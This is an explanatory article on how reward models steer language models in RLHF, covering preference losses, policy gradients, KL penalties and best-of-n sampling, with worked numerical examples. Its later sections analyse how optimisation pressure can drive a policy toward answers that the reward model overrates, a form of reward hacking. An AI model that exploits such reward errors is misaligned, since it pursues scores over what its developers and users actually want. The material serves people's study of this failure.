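# How a reward model steers a language model: direction, optimisation pressure and reward-model quality

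## How a reward model is built and used in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a number that should be higher for better answers. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, then use its scores to train a language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard stage in turning a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. During this training, the language model learns what people want only from the scores its own answers receive.

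### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Training a policy means moving probability from some answers to others.

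In most reinforcement learning, an agent takes a long series of actions, and its environment responds to each one. For language models, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the model receives one reward, at the end (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

To move probability toward better answers, training needs a function that scores them above worse ones. The rules of chess supply such a function, but nobody knows how to write one down for a helpful reply or a faithful summary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Text has the same problem. Researchers on summarisation long relied on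 ROUGE, an automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that people preferred the summaries of a model trained on a learned reward to those of a model trained on ROUGE.

RLHF relies on people's ability to compare answers. Recognising the better of two answers is often much easier than writing the ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

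### From choices to a score

The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through supervised training on about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy, which is the policy before any training against a reward model.

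Models then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a labeler (one of about 40 contractors) ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To make the reward model, the team took a supervised model, removed the final layer, which predicts tokens, and trained the network to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest policy it was used to train. The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more probable.

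In principle, a team can repeat this loop many times, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from the supervised models, so the reward model was trained on relatively few answers of the kind the trained policy would later produce.

A pile of choices does not by itself contain any scores. The link is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength r and that the probability of a person choosing answer a over answer b depends only on the difference:

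$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a scores one point more than b, the model predicts that people will choose a about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating how likely one is to defeat the other.

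Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. The larger loss leads to a stronger correction to the weights.

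Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, a and b, and 73 choose a. The average loss is lowest when a scores about one point more than b. If all 100 choose a, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The size of the gap therefore reflects how predictably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. For example, the gap can be large when two answers are nearly identical but one has a glaring typo, because everyone chooses the same way. Two essays of very different depth can have similar scores because readers disagree about them.

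The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference, and so the loss, unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. But the training data only compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't determine how scores on different prompts relate.

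People misread and misclick at some steady rate, so the Bradley-Terry model is slightly inaccurate in implying that mistakes vanish once the gap between two scores is large enough. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The loss that the two later teams used for language models has no such correction.

### True reward, recorded choice and score

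Discussions of RLHF often confuse the true reward, recorded preferences and the reward model's score. The true reward is how good an answer is by the standard people care about, and nobody observes it. A recorded preference is a particular labeler's choice of one answer over another, made under particular instructions. The score is the output of a network fitted to such choices.

Recorded preferences can differ from the true reward for ordinary reasons. InstructGPT's labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer meant. Ouyang and colleagues also asked them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. The training data therefore reflected a somewhat different standard from the developers' own. The mismatch was worse in an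 earlier OpenAI project on summaries, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, where the labelers rated the trained model's summaries highly but the researchers did not.

Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and continuous checks. Their labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. Even the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other on only 73%.

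A reward model's score only approximates the recorded preferences. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on another. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences that extend beyond the labelers they were trained on.

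It is harder to judge whether 72% is close to the best possible, because that depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If a little under half the pairs were clear-cut and the rest were coin flips, labelers would agree about 73% of the time, and no reward model could predict their choices better than that. If every pair were equally contentious and the rate of agreement were the same, a model that always named the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time.

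Papers usually report such a percentage as the reward model's accuracy. Strictly, accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward, and agreement with labelers is a proxy for it.

### Training the policy against the score

Developers train the policy for a high expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They add the penalty because the reward model has been trained on a limited range of answers. Training for a high score can move the policy to answers outside that range, where a high score may no longer correspond to a high true reward.

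Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

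The nat is simply the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A policy that has not moved is at 0 nats. One that always answers A is at ln 2, or about 0.69. Had the reference policy given A only 1%, always answering A would put the new policy at ln 100, about 4.6 nats. The divergence grows large when training makes common what used to be rare. In general form, with π for the current policy and π_ref for the reference policy,

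$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The training objective is then the expected score minus a penalty proportional to this divergence, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, [\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

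The developers choose the number β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. In the two-answer case, let A score 1 and B score 0, and set β to 0.5. The penalised objective is 0.50 if the policy keeps giving A 50% of the time, 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if it always gives A, and 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 if it gives A 90% of the time. The optimum is about 88%. Maximising the penalised objective therefore makes the higher-scoring answer more likely without eliminating the other.

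In practice, Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, subtract β times the logarithm of the probability ratio from each sampled answer's score, which is equivalent on average. Stiennon and colleagues use the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it penalises a move toward truly better answers as much as an equally long move toward worse ones.

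The algorithms that carry out this optimisation mostly belong to the policy-gradient family, which samples answers and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Three names recur:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the choice for both the summaries and InstructGPT, limits how far a single update can move the policy and uses an additional network to estimate what score to expect.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without that network: it draws several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the others.
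- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares answers within a group, usually dividing by the spread of the group's scores, and keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update.

### Origins and present use

Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically within five seconds. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it, and about an hour of feedback taught behaviours such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

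Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summarizing Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised learning. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions, and labelers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT described the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

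Learned reward models are no longer the only option for training a language model after pretraining. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides this training into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program scores the outputs, for instance by running unit tests on code or checking a final answer in mathematics, and Lambert says most of the current innovation is happening there. Reward models are still used for preference tuning, which mostly concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify. An alternative for preference tuning is direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

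Some training recipes combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular, had a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its last stage combined verifiable rewards on such problems with reward models for general preferences. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders can only guess how much of that training still uses reward models.

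## What a score tells the policy and what it leaves out

If the policy writes two summaries of a post and the reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.6, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Training provides neither a summary better than both nor an explanation of what the second one got wrong.

The Gureckis Lab, a psychology research group, uses exam grades to illustrate the same limitation in its teaching material. A student who does well gets a higher grade, but can't work out the right answer to a question from the grade alone. The grade is evaluative feedback, while the right answer would be corrective feedback. The computer scientist Barto explains that a learner with only evaluative feedback has to try alternatives, compare their evaluations and favour those that score better. For language models, the policy gradient turns those comparisons into changes to the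 network's weights.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Take a single prompt x and leave out the KL penalty for now. The aim is to raise the expected score, which is the sum of every possible answer's score weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights. Changing them changes the probabilities but not the scores, because the reward model stays fixed during this stage. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

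$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. But the derivative of ln f is the derivative of f divided by f, so ∇π equals π times ∇ ln π. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

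The sum is now an average over answers that the policy generates, so a sample is enough to estimate it. For each sampled answer, the software computes ∇ ln π, the change to the weights that would make that answer more probable. It then multiplies each change by the answer's score and averages the results.

The last step is to replace the score with the advantage. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the average of ∇ ln π is therefore zero too. This means that subtracting the same number from every score leaves ∇J unchanged. Subtracting the policy's average score on the prompt gives the advantage, A:

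$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Training pushes toward answers that score above the policy's average and away from those that score below it.

This formula uses the score only as a multiplier. It does not include the score's derivative, so it does not capture how the score would change if one word of the answer were different. Training gets that information only if the policy also writes the other version and the reward model scores it.

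### A first step with three answers

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and each has a logit, which can be any real number. An answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the three exponentials. Real language models have logits for tokens rather than whole answers, but theoretical work often makes this simplification. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for some of its proofs.

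In this simplified policy, raising the logit of an answer y slightly raises ln π(y) at a rate of 1 − π(y) and lowers the log-probability of every other answer at a rate of π(y). Putting these rates into the policy gradient gives

$$\text{push on the logit of } y = \pi(y)\,A(y) - \pi(y) \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,A(y') = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

The sum is zero because advantages average to zero. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the result this way, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a version for tasks with many steps.

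Suppose the three answers have the starting probabilities, scores and true rewards shown in the table. The average score is 0.600 × 1 + 0.399 × 2 + 0.001 × 4 = 1.402. The last column shows the probabilities after adding each answer's push to its logit once.

| Answer | Probability | Score | True reward | Advantage | Push on logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1 | 1 | −0.402 | −0.241 | 0.482 |
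| B | 0.399 | 2 | 2 | +0.598 | +0.239 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.001 | 4 | 0 | +2.598 | +0.003 | 0.001 |

The reward model is badly wrong about C, which has the highest score and the lowest true reward. Of the three possible pairs, it ranks only A and B correctly, so its accuracy is 33%. Yet the first step goes the right way. C's advantage is more than four times B's, but the push on C is about 90 times smaller, because the policy writes C only once in a thousand answers. The step moves probability from A to B, the best answer. The average score rises from 1.402 to 1.520 and the average true reward from 1.398 to 1.516. (C matters much more under strong pressure, as a later section shows.)

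Including the KL penalty would not have changed this step. The policy still equals the reference policy, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is zero for every answer.

### Only differences between scores count

Adding 100 to all three scores makes them 101, 102 and 104 and raises the average to 101.402. The advantages and the pushes stay the same.

This invariance suits a reward model fitted to comparisons, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. But training therefore treats a set of poor answers the same as a set of excellent ones with the same gaps between their scores. If every answer to a prompt is poor, training still favours the least poor.

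The scale of the scores matters. Doubling every score doubles the reward's push on the policy and makes the KL penalty half as strong relative to it, unless the algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, as GRPO usually does. If all the scores are equal, there is no push. Small differences produce small pushes and slow learning, which a later section covers.

In practice, software estimates the average push from a limited number of answers, and subtracting the average score then makes a large difference. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the update from a single sampled answer with probability P. That answer's logit changes by (1 − P) times its advantage times the step size. Every other logit changes by minus its own probability times the same advantage and step size, so the changes add up to zero. If the policy writes B, for example, B's logit rises by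 0.359, A's falls by 0.359 and C's falls by 0.0006.

Now suppose the software uses the raw scores of 101, 102 and 104. If the policy writes A, the update raises A's logit by 0.4 × 101 = 40.4, even though A has the lowest score. If the policy writes B, the update lowers A's logit by 61.2. Over very many samples, these changes still average −0.241, but a few samples would move the policy almost at random. The group comparisons in RLOO and GRPO avoid most of this noise.

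### Answers the policy doesn't write

The average push of 0.003 on C comes from rare, large changes. The policy writes C about once in 1,000 answers, and when it does, the update raises C's logit by about 2.6. After any other answer, C's logit changes by less than 0.001. C's score plays no part in training until the policy writes C. If the policy writes 32 answers to the prompt, there is about a 3% chance that C is among them, and it would take 693 answers to raise that chance to 50%.

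C is unlikely to appear, which is fortunate because its score is wrong. But an ideal answer with the same probability would be just as unlikely to appear, and one with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear, however high the reward model would score it.

In a real network, an update can also change the probability of answers that were not sampled, because all answers depend on the same weights. Making one clear explanation more likely will usually make similar explanations more likely too. The policy can therefore reach answers that it would practically never have written at the start. Early updates make these answers common enough to sample, and the reward model's scores for them then influence later updates. Until then, the way the network already generalises determines which unsampled answers gain probability, and the reward model has not scored any of them.

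Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if none of a model's attempts succeed, which is one reason to begin with a capable model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already put them close to the desired behaviour. Developers often first train a model on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some of its attempts will succeed.

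### One number for the whole answer

The logarithm turns the product of an answer's token probabilities into a sum with one term per token, and the advantage multiplies the whole sum. *Lecture 4*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, therefore uses one notation for gradients, which software computes token by token, and another for the reward, which applies to the entire sequence.

Suppose a policy answers a question about a date, and the score is 1 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. Half of its answers end with a joke, which doesn't affect the score. The policy writes four answers, and two have the right date. The average score is 0.5, so every token in the right answers has an advantage of +0.5 and every token in the wrong ones has −0.5. If both right answers happen to end with a joke and neither wrong one does, the update makes both the right date and jokes more likely.

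That coincidence occurs in one out of 16 such groups, and the opposite one is equally common. Over many groups, the effects on the joke cancel while the effect on the date accumulates. Training can therefore isolate the part of an answer that produced the score, but only by averaging over many answers that differ in that part.

Even with unlimited samples, an early sentence gets credit for whatever the policy tends to write after it. If an opening usually leads to the right date, training makes that opening more common, even if readers find it pointless.

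PPO's additional network can speed this up. After each token, it estimates the likely final score, and a sudden drop in the estimate suggests where an answer went wrong. But the network has to learn its estimates from the same whole-answer scores.

A single number also doesn't show what kind of fault an answer has. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes two critiques, one of a redundant but correct response and one of a compact response with many typos. Both critiques could be converted to a reward of 0.8, even though the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. If the policy's average reward on the prompt is 0.6, training makes both responses more likely, including the redundancy and the typos.

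Some judges produce much more than a number. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains language models to imitate people, using judges that return separate scores for different qualities, written critiques and suggestions. Standard reinforcement learning compresses all of this into one reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much of this feedback they keep. Methods that train on full critiques keep the most, process supervision, which evaluates the intermediate steps of an answer, keeps less, and methods that reduce a judgement to one number keep the least.

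An ordinary reward model is at that far end, and it has no critique to discard. It is trained on comparisons that record which answer a labeler chose but not why. If labelers reject a long answer because of one false sentence, the reward model has to learn from many other comparisons that the problem was the false sentence, not the length.

### Measuring the direction again

The pushes in the table apply to a policy that gives A 60% of the time. After one step, the average score rises to 1.520, so B's advantage falls from 0.598 to 0.480. If B became nearly certain, the average would approach 2 and B's advantage would approach zero, although its score would still be 2. An advantage depends on what else the policy writes, so a calculated advantage becomes inaccurate as the policy changes.

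Too large a step can even move the policy away from the highest-scoring answer. A single step 30 times as long as the one in the table would make B almost certain and cut C's probability to about two in a million, even though C has the highest score. The policy gradient is the direction of fastest improvement from the current policy, which need not be the direction of the highest-scoring answer. Training therefore takes small steps and re-estimates the gradient after each one. Razin and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses small learning rates, and PPO's limit on each update serves the same purpose.

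The KL penalty also has to be recalculated. It had no effect on the first step, but with β at 0.5 it would now subtract 0.13 from B's score and add 0.11 to A's, because B is now more common than in the reference policy and A is less common.

Reusing old answers is risky because those drawn before the first step contain too many As and too few Bs for the new policy. Software can correct for this by weighting each answer by its new probability divided by its old one, which is 0.80 for A and 1.30 for B. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies a correction of this kind to each token in its experiments.

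The correction for a whole answer can become extreme when the answer is long. If a new policy is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that reinforcement learning on language models is unusually sensitive to such mismatches. Even tiny numerical differences between the program that writes the answers and the program that updates the weights can make training collapse.

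### Learning from a demonstration

Supervised training, the stage that produces the reference policy, also uses the gradient of the log-probability, but a person has written the answer, so the policy doesn't have to find it. Suppose the policy would give the demonstrated answer only once in a thousand times, like C. Imitation pushes that answer's logit up by 0.999, nearly 400 times the average push on C under the policy gradient. The demonstrated answer remains the target as the policy changes, so the push continues in the same direction until the policy always gives that answer.

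A demonstration also gives feedback on every token, because it shows which token should come next. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, estimates that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per answer, regardless of length. In one experiment, the company's researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, scored right or wrong. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits.

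If so little information is enough, training shouldn't need to change many parameters. The researchers tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest version adds about 3 million, and training only those worked as well as training the full network. This result fits the estimate but doesn't measure the information directly. A reward model's score can take many values, so it could carry more than one bit, though still far less than a demonstration thousands of tokens long.

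It is less clear why so few bits can have such a large effect. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that the bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of the information from imitation goes into predicting incidental wording. The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. This explanation is reasonable, but a footnote sets aside the problem of misspecified rewards. With a reward model, the bits concern the score, so they help only as far as the score matches the true reward.

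Demonstrations are limited too, because each one shows a single good answer out of many and gives no information about which of the policy's other answers come close. They also can't easily take a policy beyond what the demonstrators can write, whereas comparisons can, as the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model showed.

Evaluation can also provide a target for the policy to learn from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes one approach that takes an answer, a written critique of it and a revised answer, and trains the model to produce the revision. Early versions left the critique out of the training text, but later ones kept it so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction.

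### The game of "warmer, colder"

In some ways, training against a reward model resembles the children's game in which one player hides a thimble and calls "warmer" or "colder" as another player moves closer to it or farther away. The searcher is never told where the thimble is. The calls only compare places the searcher has tried, and a call that was right in one part of the room may be wrong in another.

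Unlike a single searcher, the policy spreads its probability over several answers at once. In the three-answer example, it gives A 60%, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. Training shifts probability toward answers that score above average. C has the highest score, but the policy samples it only about once in 1,000 tries, so training rarely uses that score.

A more serious difference is that the caller in the game knows where the thimble is, while the reward model is more like a caller who has watched other people search and is guessing.

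Scoring errors can do more damage when they are consistent than when they are random. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 graded a smaller model's short stories out of 100. Its independent grades for the same task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If these errors follow a normal distribution, two stories whose average grades differ by 3 points will be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time when each is graded once. Averaging several grades for each story would reduce that noise. An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't help. If it wrongly favours one kind of answer, it will consistently steer the policy toward that kind, and the policy has no way to detect the error from the scores.

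A child also knows that there is a thimble and can use the pattern of calls to guess where it is. Whether a policy comes to represent a goal in any similar way is disputed, and a later section discusses this.

Finally, the game ends when the searcher finds the thimble, but training against a reward model has no natural end. As long as some of the policy's answers score higher than others, the policy gradient still gives a direction in which to update the policy, so the developers have to decide when to stop.

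## How optimisation pressure is measured

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a method favours answers with high scores. Keeping only the top 1% of a policy's answers applies more pressure than keeping the top half. Every reward model has errors, so developers need to know how much pressure they are applying. Most measure it by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

The number of training steps, the computing time and the score reached are easier to read off but less suitable as measures of optimisation pressure. Ten training steps at a high learning rate can change a policy more than a thousand at a low one, and a strong KL penalty can keep the policy almost unchanged as the step count rises. Computing time depends on the size of the network. Drawing four answers and keeping the best takes far more computation with a model of 175 billion parameters than with one of 1.3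 billion, but the selection is equally strict. The score reached depends on the scale of the scores and on the prompt. If the likely answers to a prompt all have nearly the same score, even very strict selection barely raises the average.

### Why KL divergence

OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. Suppose software draws answers from the reference policy until one falls in the top 1% by score. Every answer in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. The logarithm of the probability ratio is ln 100 for every answer that can still appear, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the software accepts the top half instead, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In general, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the share of answers that pass.

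Most methods have no such cutoff, but the KL divergence still applies because it depends only on the two policies' probabilities. Developers can estimate it from sampled answers without knowing the true reward, and RLHF software usually calculates it anyway for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it as a distance in 2020, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a limit on optimisation pressure as a KL budget.

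### The cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single answer from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives the formula:

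$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a new reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.99% |

The last column is n/(n + 1). If the software draws one more answer for comparison, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n chooses from n of them.

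For large n the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each further nat multiplies the number of answers needed per prompt by e, about 2.7. Reaching 8.01 nats takes 8,192 answers, reaching 10 takes about 60,000, and reaching 20 would take 1.3 billion. OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation. In its experiments on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

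### When the formula is too high

The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which is accurate only if no single answer or score has a noticeable probability. Early users of the formula often applied it to language models without stating this condition. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

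Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, so as n grows, the policy gives the better answer almost every time. It can't diverge further than always giving that answer, which limits its divergence to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps growing with n and gives 8.01 nats at n = 8,192.

The formula is nearly exact if the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues write this condition as n²δ ≪ 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 256, the most likely answer must have a probability well below 1 in 65,000. Long, open-ended answers often meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. When the team gave Google's Gemma 9B model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a value well above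 the true divergence at n = 20.

Published comparisons that rely on the formula may therefore overstate how far best-of-n moved from the reference policy, which can make it look worse than it is, but never better. Beirami and colleagues propose another estimate, which uses the reference policy's probability of the answer best-of-n selected. In their numerical tests, this estimate stayed close to the true value.

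### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty has an exact solution, at least on paper. Take the objective for a single prompt, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, and write both parts as one average over the policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} \Big]$$

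The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* is obtained by exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

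The table applies it to answers A, B and C from the previous section, which have scores of 1, 2 and a wrongly high 4.

| β | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 64% | 1.2% | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 75% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% | 3.76 | 5.80 |

The first training step hardly changed C's probability, but the optimum for a small β gives C most of the probability.

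Tilting can only reweight answers that the reference policy might already give, because multiplying a probability of zero by any exponential leaves it at zero. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice tilting can favour almost any answer, but a very unlikely one needs a large score lead. Tilting multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores. An answer that starts at one in a billion needs a lead of about 20.7β, or more than 10 points when β is 0.5, to become as likely as one that starts near certainty.

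Best-of-n comes close to this optimum, even though it involves no β and uses only the order of the scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that the two distributions approach each other as answers grow longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a similar result, in which the divergence between them, divided by answer length, shrinks to zero. The total divergence over a whole answer could still be substantial.

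Best-of-n also does well on win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the reference policy with the reward model as judge. Assuming continuous scores, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest win rate possible at each divergence. At 0.64 nats, the maximum is 80.4%, and best-of-4 reaches 80%. Using a cutoff that accepts the first answer scoring in the top 53% gives the same divergence but a win rate of only about 74%.

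### Equal divergence, unequal exploitation

The KL divergence doesn't show which answers gained probability. In the three-answer example, the tilted policy for β = 0.5 is 0.73 nats from the reference policy. A policy that gives B about 96% of the time, A about 4% and C never is also 0.73 nats away. The two policies have similar average scores, 2.05 for the tilted policy and 1.96 for the other. But the tilted policy gives C, which the reward model scores too highly, 10% of the time, so its average true reward is only 1.64, while the other policy's is 1.96.

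*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, among policies within the same KL limit, RLHF can select one whose average utility is exponentially lower than that of the best available. In the example used in the proof, the fitted reward model scores one answer above another that has higher average utility, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on the worse answer. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

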